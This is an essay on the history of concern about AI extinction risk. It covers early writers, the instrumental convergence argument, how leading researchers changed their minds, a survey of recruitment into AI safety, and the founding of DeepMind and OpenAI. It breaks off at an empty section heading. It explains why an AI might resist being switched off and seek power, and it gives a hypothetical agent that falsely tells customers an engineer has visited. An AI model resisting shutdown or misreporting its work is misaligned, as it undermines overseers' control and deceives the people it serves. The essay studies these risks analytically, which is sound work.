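If anyone in AI safety did work that nobody else would have attempted for ten years, it was probably Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle, who argued long before computers could hold a conversation that advanced AI might kill everyone. Whether the concern would have arisen without them depends on whether it means a general worry that machines will displace humanity, a detailed argument for why that would happen, or paid research on the problem, since each can exist without the next. The general worry may have arisen without these early advocates, but they may still have brought the research forward by years.

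### An old worry

The novelist Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals had, that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would end up like well-treated horses or dogs. He recommended destroying every machine, perhaps not entirely seriously. George Eliot took up the theme in 1879 in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book. Her narrator imagines unconscious machines that repair and reproduce themselves and crowd out humanity by natural selection. He thinks their lack of consciousness would make them more efficient.

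In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and said people should expect them to "take control". *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) quotes this warning and asks why so many of today's researchers play down the danger. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised a different concern in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so people should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He compared such machines to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water after the apprentice wants it to stop.

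I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, doubted that anyone could keep it confined, and argued that competition would defeat any ban. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might all copy themselves uncontrollably. He wanted people to give up some kinds of research.

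Multiple discovery requires people to reach an idea independently, and most of these authors did not. Turing referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a country has destroyed its machines. Good knew Turing, Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky has written that reading Vinge as a teenager set the direction of his work. Joy began to worry after talking to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Eliot may well have read Butler. Wiener is the clearest case of someone who reached the worry independently. Even so, two or three separate origins before 1970 make the basic worry look nearly inevitable.

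These writers mostly claimed that machines *might* take over. Showing that they probably will, or that engineers should do something in particular about it, requires further argument. Hardly anyone researched how to keep intelligent machines under control in the 49 years between Turing's lecture and the founding of Yudkowsky's institute. Computers were so weak that few people had a reason to, so the gap doesn't prove that nobody would ever have started. Still, no field had formed even though famous people had stated the worry clearly.

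### Three authors, one conversation

The modern argument explains why machines with completely different goals might become dangerous in the same way. Suppose a machine values achieving some goal at V. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and a 10% chance if somebody switches it off, because someone else may finish the job. Running is then worth 0.9V and stopping is worth 0.1V, so the machine prefers to keep running whether its goal is to cure malaria or to make paperclips. More generally, any cheap step that raises the chance of success from q to p is attractive, because

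pV > qV

for every positive V when p is greater than q. Acquiring money and computing power, and stopping people from changing the machine's goal, would raise the chance of success for almost any goal. This is called instrumental convergence. The calculation assumes that the machine plans ahead in this way, and that its designers have given it no reason to accept being switched off.

Bostrom's 2003 paper conveyed the danger mainly through the paperclip example. Yudkowsky, in a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, emphasised that few possible kinds of mind resemble human ones. He argued that an AI indifferent to people could kill them because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was more systematic in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He started from the economic theory of rational choice, in which an agent with inconsistent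 preferences wastes resources. From this he expected AI systems to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. In 2012 Bostrom separated the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal from the claim that many final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which allowed critics to accept one and reject the other.

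The early arguments for AI extinction risk should probably count as one discovery by a group of people who talked to each other, although their dates look like those of several independent discoveries. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky, Shulman and Legg, three of Ngo's eleven founders, for discussing his ideas, and Bostrom's 2012 paper builds explicitly on Omohundro's. It isn't certain whether Bostrom or Yudkowsky came up with the paperclip example. Omohundro is a partial exception, since he might have reached the same conclusion through economics without knowing these people.

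Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is better evidence that an outsider could have found the argument. In a 1984 afterword to a novella by Vinge, he warned that a small accident of careless design could lead very powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's. Stuart Russell's standard textbook credits Minsky with the example of a program that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and takes over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, but Minsky never developed the idea. Russell began to warn publicly about losing control of AI in 2013, after the 2010 edition of his textbook had cited both Yudkowsky and Omohundro, so he did not discover the argument independently.

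### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

By their own accounts, Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly because of language models. Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had always "kind of ignored the existential threat". He was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the systems he was building, but he now thought digital intelligence might be better because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something and immediately share it. He later gave an academic audience the same two reasons, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

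Neither reason comes from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But when Lazarus asked how such a system could do harm, Hinton gave an answer very close to Omohundro's. He said that people will let AI systems create subgoals, and that the systems will immediately try to get more power because it makes everything else easier. He named no source and may have worked this out himself, but he had known a related argument for years. In 2015 he told The New Yorker, for its profile of Bostrom, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, except that babies control their mothers. He gave Lazarus the same example in 2023. In 2015 he had expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070.

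Bengio's change of mind is better documented. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understanding its argument about misaligned AI, but not absorbing what it meant for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he grew more impressed. After GPT-4, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

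Both stories fit an argument with two premises. The first is that if people build AI that surpasses them without knowing how to control it, they may lose control for good. The second is that they may build such AI soon. The advocates had spent years on the first premise, and Bengio could follow it by 2019. He accepted the second because of language models, and acted only after that. Credit is hard to divide between the advocates and the language models when the result needed both.

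If Bengio had seen the same models but had no safety literature to read, he would probably still have been alarmed, but perhaps about something else. The first dangers he describes in his account are malicious uses of language models against democracy, public safety and national security. After he "started reading more about AI safety", he concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Without that reading, he might have campaigned mainly about misuse. Even the open letter he signed in 2023, which asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, came from the Future of Life Institute.

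These accounts rely on memory, and people often don't know what prepared them to change their minds. Bengio admits that he had been "looking the other way" about the possibility of catastrophe. If so, the new models may have mattered partly because he lost his best excuse for ignoring it.

### What researchers thought by default

David Krueger had been making the case to Bengio for years. In his memoir *Diary of a doomer*, he describes starting a master's degree in Bengio's group in Montreal in 2013, already worried about extinction. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, that they looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or that they had never really considered the question. Most had never really considered it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that the AI would eat the Earth, and everyone looked at him as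 if he were crazy.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the next year and annoyed nearly all the AI researchers he knew. Bengio attributed the concerns to people reading too much science fiction, and sent the group's mailing list a radio interview in which he played them down. Krueger disagreed, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. In one email Krueger quoted a passage saying that a system pursuing a task would naturally try to avoid being stopped. So Bengio received the instrumental convergence argument from his own student about eight years before he took up the cause. He thanks Krueger, among others, at the end of his 2023 essay. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he writes that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which would date his interest to around the time of these emails.

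Krueger's worry is some evidence that concern about AI extinction risk would have arisen without its early advocates. A fellow student who admired Kurzweil convinced him in 2007 that AI would be the most important event in human history, and he came to fear that competition would drive people to replace themselves with machines. But he had seen similar arguments in "obscure corners of the internet" and thought them pretty good, so he did not reach his view entirely independently. As far as he knows, he was only the second person to enter AI research largely because of extinction risk.

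Krueger thinks *Superintelligence* started discussions that would otherwise not have happened for a long time, because researchers took up the subject only when they felt they had to defend themselves in public. That is plausible, although he is an advocate recalling his own campaign, and the book was not the only source of publicity. Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark had published a warning in April 2014, a few months before the book. Krueger has also told Canadian members of parliament that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. If so, the taboo would have held back other people who might have raised the alarm, and researchers' silence is poor evidence of what they privately believed. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by a team from the AI safety community, the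 median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

Many experts still don't know the arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about 10% of those approached. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Familiarity with the alignment problem was higher, at 47%. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% expected such drives even though they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard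 the name.

This suggests that concern does not depend on having studied the early authors. It doesn't show that the respondents thought of the danger independently, because they answered after years of news coverage, some of which the early authors had inspired. People more interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply.

Field argues that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature. Of the respondents less familiar with scalable oversight, 41% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept, which concerns how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. But the relationship is often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worried people may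 also read more about the risks. Field then gave each participant a short passage by Russell, Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or from an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's views. Only 87 people remained at that stage, split into four groups, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits Bengio's experience that arguments alone did little.

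### Imagining the world without them

In October 2025 one writer imagined a history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton and Russell never become worried, and nobody outside science fiction takes AGI seriously. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Engineers still invent the techniques behind language models, and cloud providers quietly sell the models for office work, describing them as clever parrots. The providers reach the training scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2025, about three years later than it was reached in reality.

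In this hypothetical world, AI systems still cause problems, but nobody draws general conclusions from them. For example, a telecoms company's automated agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. Software vendors respond to such incidents with better monitoring dashboards. Meanwhile, chips have become much cheaper and more plentiful, so when companies decide to build much larger models, they can do so very quickly. By 2028, AI progress has nearly caught up with the fast forecasts made in the real world. People then start to see safety as urgent, but probably too late.

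The writer says that this is a story, not evidence. He was answering people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for speeding up AI, and wanted to show that without them, AI progress might have started later and then gone faster, with little attention to safety. But the story removes much more than the early advocates. He also assumes that no eminent people worry about the risk, though PaLM could have shocked Hinton even if Yudkowsky had never written anything. The rapid catch-up also depends on Europe's monopoly supplier of advanced chipmaking machines licensing its technology to several other companies, which is unrelated to the advocates.

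The main reply was that the world of 2025 would look much the same without the early advocates. Different people and companies would be in the lead, AI would be perhaps six to twelve months behind, and there would be less talk of doom and less alignment work. Technically minded people already knew about the Turing test, Deep Blue's victory at chess, Moore's law and films about robot uprisings, and Kurzweil and others were publishing dates for when computers would overtake people. On this view, the advocates' introductions between founders and funders slightly sped up or improved deals that others would have made anyway.

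The author answered that people treat technology as if it were predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field, and noted that society neglected solar power for decades. He also doubted that engineers would have linked faults in their products to a risk to humanity, since they routinely fix failures without any theory about the goals a more capable system might have.

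The two sides therefore make different assumptions about what technologists would do if nobody warned them. The author expects them to see each failure as a bug to patch. His critic thinks they would have absorbed enough about thinking machines to pursue human-level AI anyway, and that at least some of them would notice the danger. Krueger's experience supports the author for the 2010s, when experts at one of the world's best laboratories had hardly considered the question, while Hinton's supports the critic for the years after 2022. Another participant suggested that a scandal, such as chatbots driving users to suicide, might have prompted demands to give AI human values, but conceded that Meta's handling of its own chatbots made this doubtful.

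### How long the delay might have been

Nobody can measure these delays, but the history rules out some answers.

Without its early advocates, the basic worry would have arisen no later, because Butler and Turing had already expressed it. Leading scientists' public alarm closely followed the models, so if the models had arrived six to twelve months later, the alarm would have too. Without a literature to read or a letter to sign, these scientists might have taken another year or two. A total delay of six months to three years seems reasonable.

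The detailed argument for AI extinction risk was in print by 2008. Without its early advocates, a delay of five to ten years seems most likely. It might have been only about two years if Omohundro would have reached the argument largely on his own, or about fifteen if nobody had worked it out until capable language models made the question pressing. Minsky and Wiener had already come up with most of the ideas it required, but few people had a reason to combine them before neural networks began to improve rapidly in 2012.

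The research field probably depended most on its advocates, because it needed people and money as well as ideas. Experimental work on alignment began to enter mainstream machine learning in about 2016. Some research on reliability would have happened anyway, since companies want products that work. But work aimed specifically at keeping control of systems smarter than people might have begun only between 2023 and 2026, in response to the public alarm. Someone like Russell might have started it sooner, so the delay would perhaps have been four to ten years. For most of that range, the field would have started after ChatGPT's release.

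What matters for safety is how much preparation time people lose before powerful AI arrives. That is

time lost = delay to the field − delay to AI

If the field had started eight years late and AI development had run one year late, the world would have lost seven years of preparation. In the October 2025 story, AI development is about three years late at first, which reduces the loss to about five years. By 2028 it has nearly caught up, and the loss is almost eight years.

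The amount of work done in those eight years was small by later standards. Even if the field had had 400 full-time workers throughout (its estimated size in 2022), it would have produced 3,200 person-years of research. The 1,100 workers of 2025 could do that much in about three years, except for any work that has to happen in sequence. But without the earlier start, many of them would probably have been doing something else.

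## How far a few authors and mentors brought people into the field

The best evidence on who drew people into AI safety comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. The respondents did "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future, or were interested in doing it. Some worked on AI, others on biosecurity or on building up the effective altruism movement. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) reports that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, which makes them an unusual group.

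Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey by asking advisers in each area to suggest people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to their notice since about mid-2017. It invited 242 people, and 217 of them answered a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, thinks most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018. The survey therefore gives little information about the people who joined Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the 2000s, and none about anyone who entered the field after ChatGPT's release.

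### How respondents gave credit

Respondents first listed anything in their lives that had made them likely to do more good than people of similar ability and background, then chose the four most important factors. Next they rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave each influence 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and used the same numbers as negative scores for hindrances. Respondents could give the top rating only three times. Finally, they named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

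This produced four measures of influence: the points, the top-three choices, the top-four factors, and the number of people who mentioned something in their open answers. Open Philanthropy's advisers also estimated the value of each respondent's career, and some results are weighted by those estimates. Most of these private weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so the advisers evidently thought the value of careers varied greatly even within this select group.

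### A flatter distribution than expected

In Open Philanthropy's points system, the best items in the survey scored about 40 times as much as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. These results looked substantially flatter than a distribution the organisers had thought plausible beforehand, in which a few efforts to build the community mattered over 100 times more than the rest.

Because no influence had a share above 10%, the effective number of influences is at least 10, compared with 1.8 for AI safety funders in 2025. By this measure, influence over recruits was much less concentrated than funding.

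The scoring probably made the results look somewhat flatter than they were. Respondents could give a book that changed their life only ten times as many points as a conference that barely affected them. The list also included only things the organisers already thought important, so it left out many obscure blogs and failed projects that would have scored near zero. But it doesn't seem to have missed any major influence. Wait But Why, a popular blog, came closest to a surprise in the open answers, and it was important to only a few respondents.

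The split between kinds of influence depends on whether conversations count.

| | The 34 listed items, across several measures | With conversations included, on one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Conversations with specific people | not counted | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other written content | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

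The second column comes from the top-four factors and covers only about 38% of the 867 answers. The other answers were factors such as a supportive family or an open mind, or were too general to assign to anyone in particular, such as "EA community". Conversations with specific people therefore made up about 12% of all the factors respondents listed, and written content about 6%.

### Evidence for both sides

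The survey results for individual writers give some support to the view that a few people made most of the difference. Three of the seven influences that most consistently scored well were the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Rose concludes that some individuals' writing influenced the respondents at least as much as whole organisations did. Another of the seven was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, so he arguably deserves some of the credit for the organisations' influence too.

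Someone who thinks most contributors were replaceable can point to the 10% limit and to how people first heard about these ideas. About 36% of first contacts involved a friend, relative or other acquaintance, but Open Philanthropy found that respondents named nobody more than twice as the person who had introduced them. School and university classes introduced about 4% of respondents, more than Bostrom's work did. That comparison understates Bostrom's reach, because others met his ideas second-hand, for example through Wait But Why's article on superintelligence, which drew on his work and Kurzweil's.

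The results for mentors are harder to interpret. On the top-four measure, some individuals who are not mainly known as authors scored as well as organisations, through conversations, advice and introductions. This fits the finding about first contacts if mentors matter mostly once someone is already interested. But the numbers are small. Fewer than 16 respondents credited each of the organisations that came third, fourth and fifth on the unweighted version of this measure, so a mentor could rival one of them by helping perhaps a dozen people. The scores also depend on Open Philanthropy's judgement calls. If someone listed career coaching from 80,000 Hours, for example, it gave half the credit to the charity and half to the coach.

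When a respondent loved *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, after a friend recommended it, Open Philanthropy credited the book. Rose suspected that this reflected an intuition that any friend could have recommended it but no other book could have replaced it. That is a reasonable intuition about the book, but it doesn't show that the respondent would have stayed away from AI safety without reading it.

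### University groups

Local and student groups did especially well when respondents answered without a list in front of them. When those answers were weighted, the groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but a few received most of the credit. Open Philanthropy calculates that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had 44% of the points for groups, or 53% after weighting by career. The top ten groups had 63%, or 73% after weighting.

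The leading groups had a head start, because some groups at other top universities began only in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had also founded or organised the group they credited. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, but people who start one are usually already interested.

Most groups at the top 15 universities had little effect on the respondents, so able students alone don't seem to explain why some groups did well. The quality of the organisers may be part of the explanation. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* claims that university groups can drastically increase the number of students who enter the field, but easily fall apart without strong organisers.

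A successful group was not essential, however. Rose names MIT and Princeton as places where groups might have had much more impact than they did. Yet according to Rose's education figures, MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to be among the respondents, which suggests that many people at MIT entered the field another way.

### Missing people and missing comparisons

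The survey mostly reached people who stayed in AI safety. Anyone who read Yudkowsky, disliked him and went into another career was very unlikely to be invited to respond and lower his score. Organisations and writings associated with rationalism drew negative reactions from respondents more often than others did, though some had a large positive effect overall, so they probably also put off some people who went into other careers.

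People in Open Philanthropy's network chose the sample, and some of the advisers worked for organisations on the list. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy could see their names. It came first or second on the measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th when respondents answered unprompted. Open Philanthropy sensibly advises readers to ignore most of its own ranking.

Even honest respondents may not know what influenced them most. In a sample of 50, about a fifth gave inconsistent answers. They named one of the listed items among their four most important factors, but when they chose their top three from the list, they preferred an item that had not been among those four. Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how to attract more people very similar to themselves, and the 126 who answered gave very diverse advice.

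The largest gap is that no one has tested what else would have recruited the same people. The questionnaire included a question about whether another event would have had a similar effect, but the four measures don't use the answers. Training programmes have the same problem. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* finds that none of 17 programmes has compared its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected.

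An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people join the field because of a book, and each would otherwise have had a 15% chance every year of joining by some other route. After t years, the number who would still not have joined without the book is

100 × 0.85^t

which is 44 after five years and 20 after ten. The book then gets credit for all 100 people in a survey, although more than half would have joined within five years anyway. The calculation assumes that the other routes would still exist without the author. If the friends, blogs and career advisers who provide them got their ideas from the same book, the chance of joining another way would be lower and the author's impact greater.

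### Who the major books moved

Sales figures and famous readers, such as Elon Musk in the case of *Superintelligence*, don't show how many people changed careers because of a book. Of the four major books, *Superintelligence* has the best evidence of this effect, because Bostrom's works did so well in the survey. But the survey grouped all his writing together, so the book's own share is unknown.

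Other evidence about *Superintelligence* is anecdotal. One effective altruist used an online course's chat group to find people who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety, and asked what had first convinced them. She reported three suitable answers, all mentioning *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. One of the people she had contacted then objected that they had not mentioned the book.

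The best-documented reader of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is Bengio, who followed its argument but didn't change his own work until after ChatGPT. Readers in Field's experiment liked an essay by Russell best of the passages, though it didn't clearly change their opinions. An earlier pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, showed introductory texts to 28 machine learning researchers. They preferred technical pieces, usually by other machine learning researchers, to philosophical ones. Russell may therefore be better placed than Bostrom to persuade that audience, but researchers who like a text won't necessarily join the field.

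Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, covers existential risks in general and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at about one in ten. The survey took place about six months later and mostly recorded older influences, so it cannot be used to judge the book's effect. No published study seems to have counted the people who went into AI safety because of the book.

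It is too early to make such a count for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. People in the 2020 survey typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing about the ideas. If the book's readers take as long, many of its recruits would not appear in a similar survey until 2027 to 2029. The authors' meeting with Senator Sanders in February 2026 is evidence of political attention, a different kind of influence.

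### Where newcomers come from now

The early authors' share of recruitment has probably fallen, but most of the evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists in general, which, unlike Open Philanthropy's, are open to anyone. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, had "clearly declined" as a way into the movement, while 80,000 Hours brought in 17% of newcomers in both 2018 and 2019. The share of respondents introduced by LessWrong fell from 39.1% in 2014 to under 10% by 2024, when the share for 80,000 Hours was almost 16%.

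One person could still reach many newcomers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 15.2% of those who got involved that year had first heard of effective altruism from a podcast. Among podcast listeners who gave details, 59% named the writer and broadcaster Sam Harris. If those who gave no details were similar, his podcast introduced about 9% of the year's newcomers. This supports the idea that individuals matter, but Harris was an outsider with a large audience, so it doesn't show that only the early authors could bring people in.

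LessWrong's decline as an entry point also exaggerates the decline in Yudkowsky's influence. People who arrive through a podcast may read him or Bostrom later and only then decide to work on AI. Transformer's claim that Yudkowsky's writing drew in many prominent researchers is consistent with this, but Transformer gives no numbers.

Surveys of people interested in AI safety itself are scarcer, and their results can depend on who shares the link. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, shared one survey as widely as it could. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a former staff member estimated from the timing of the answers that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. This shows how many interested people one presenter can reach, but it doesn't mean he recruited half the field.

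More recent entrants seem to have a wider choice of introductions. 80,000 Hours says that public projects, such as its own podcast and videos and *AI 2027* (a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025), are often someone's first introduction to AI safety, though the charity has an interest in thinking so. Either way, the routes that brought people in before 2018 can't account for most of today's workforce. If the field grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, at least 64% of the 2025 workforce had joined since 2022.

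The early authors' share of recruits can also fall while the number they attract rises. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. If the early authors had inspired 40 of 100 applications before that growth and 200 of 2,000 after it, their share would have fallen from 40% to 10%, but the number of people they attracted would have grown fivefold.

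## What the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Some of the people who read Bostrom or met Yudkowsky started companies instead of joining research groups. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried that AI might cause a catastrophe, and the three companies have made much of the progress towards AGI since 2010. If those founders had done something else, other people might have built similar labs, perhaps later and perhaps with less concern for safety. Several of the people involved have since competed with or sued one another, so documents they wrote at the time are better evidence than their current recollections.

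### DeepMind

Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. The next year he met Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, while both were doing research at a neuroscience unit at University College London. They wanted to build AGI and thought a company would give them a better chance than a university. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family, joined them.

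Few investors would have taken the plan seriously in 2010. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are unlikely to have invented it, because they now regard effects of this kind with "ambivalence or regret".

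The introduction mattered because it came early. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history explains that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google had started its Brain project in 2011, Hinton and two students built a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun in 2013. These developments don't seem to have depended on Yudkowsky. If Hassabis and Legg had failed to raise money in 2010, they could probably have raised it by 2013 or joined one of the big companies. A similar group of researchers would then have existed one to three years later, though an employer might have made them work on products instead of AGI.

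A leading AI lab with different founders would probably have cared less about safety than DeepMind did. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", while Yann LeCun, the first head of Facebook's AI lab, has long dismissed fears of extinction. DeepMind's founders also asked for safety terms when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. News reports at the time said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board, and co-founder Demis Hassabis later said the terms ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2019, *1843* magazine described a further agreement that would give an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

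These terms achieved little. By later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, with Musk present, and a few months later he helped launch a competitor. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused DeepMind's request for more independence. In 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons, in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. DeepMind had sold itself partly because it was short of money, so it was in a weak position to bind its buyer. Although the terms are good evidence of what the founders wanted in 2014, they do little to show that Google behaved differently as a result.

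### OpenAI

The best source on OpenAI's founding is the correspondence released during Musk's lawsuit against it, which Habryka collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two sides chose much of what became public, so the record is probably incomplete, but the founders wrote the emails before they had any reason to prepare for a trial.

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, and expected to recruit many of the world's top 50 researchers. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide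 how to use it in difficult cases. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Moskovitz, and Musk agreed to everything.

In November Altman planned to require board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. (The board's power turned out to be limited in 2023, when it removed Altman and he returned within days.) But the founders emphasized safety less when they addressed the public. Musk and Altman each drafted an opening paragraph for the December launch announcement, and both wrote about benefiting humanity and spreading AI widely without mentioning safety. Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent.

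Three weeks later an acquaintance warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger, and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander, one of Ngo's eleven founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Alexander's argument had reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks of publication, and they took it as a reason to become more secretive later but didn't reconsider whether to build the technology.

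DeepMind worried Altman and Musk much more. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped".

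Musk's money was less important than it looked. He wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's claim that, as a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. If so, he gave less than a third of the total, and less than the $20 million a year for three years that Altman had requested, according to Tech Emails, an online archive. Musk's promise and reputation were probably harder to replace than his money, because they persuaded researchers to turn down Google.

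In the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, one reader argues that OpenAI would never have launched without Musk, who backed it because he was afraid of Google co-founder Larry Page controlling AGI. Musk has told the same story on television. Another reader thinks that if Musk hadn't quarreled with Page, he would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead, because people like him want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else. The second reader is probably right about Musk, who recalls deciding at university that AI was one of five things that would most affect humanity's future. But an AI company that Musk founded a few years later, without Altman or Sutskever, might have been very different.

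### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The tweet was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky thinks accelerating AGI is a disaster. Altman also wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI was founded.

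Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the 2015 emails that Habryka collected, but other documents show that Altman was paying attention to people close to him. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the second part of the post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, and he attended the conference in Puerto Rico the following January. The safety community clearly influenced how both men thought about AI before they founded OpenAI, but the documents don't show that Yudkowsky himself was "critical".

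Some start-up would have tried to sell large language models even without OpenAI. AI21 Labs was founded in 2017 and Cohere in 2019, and neither had founders known for worrying about human extinction, though OpenAI's early work may have encouraged both to focus on large models. Without Altman and Musk, a well-funded competitor to Google might have appeared between about 2018 and 2021. It would probably have been an ordinary company, with no non-profit in charge and no early commitment to safety.

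### What the court decided

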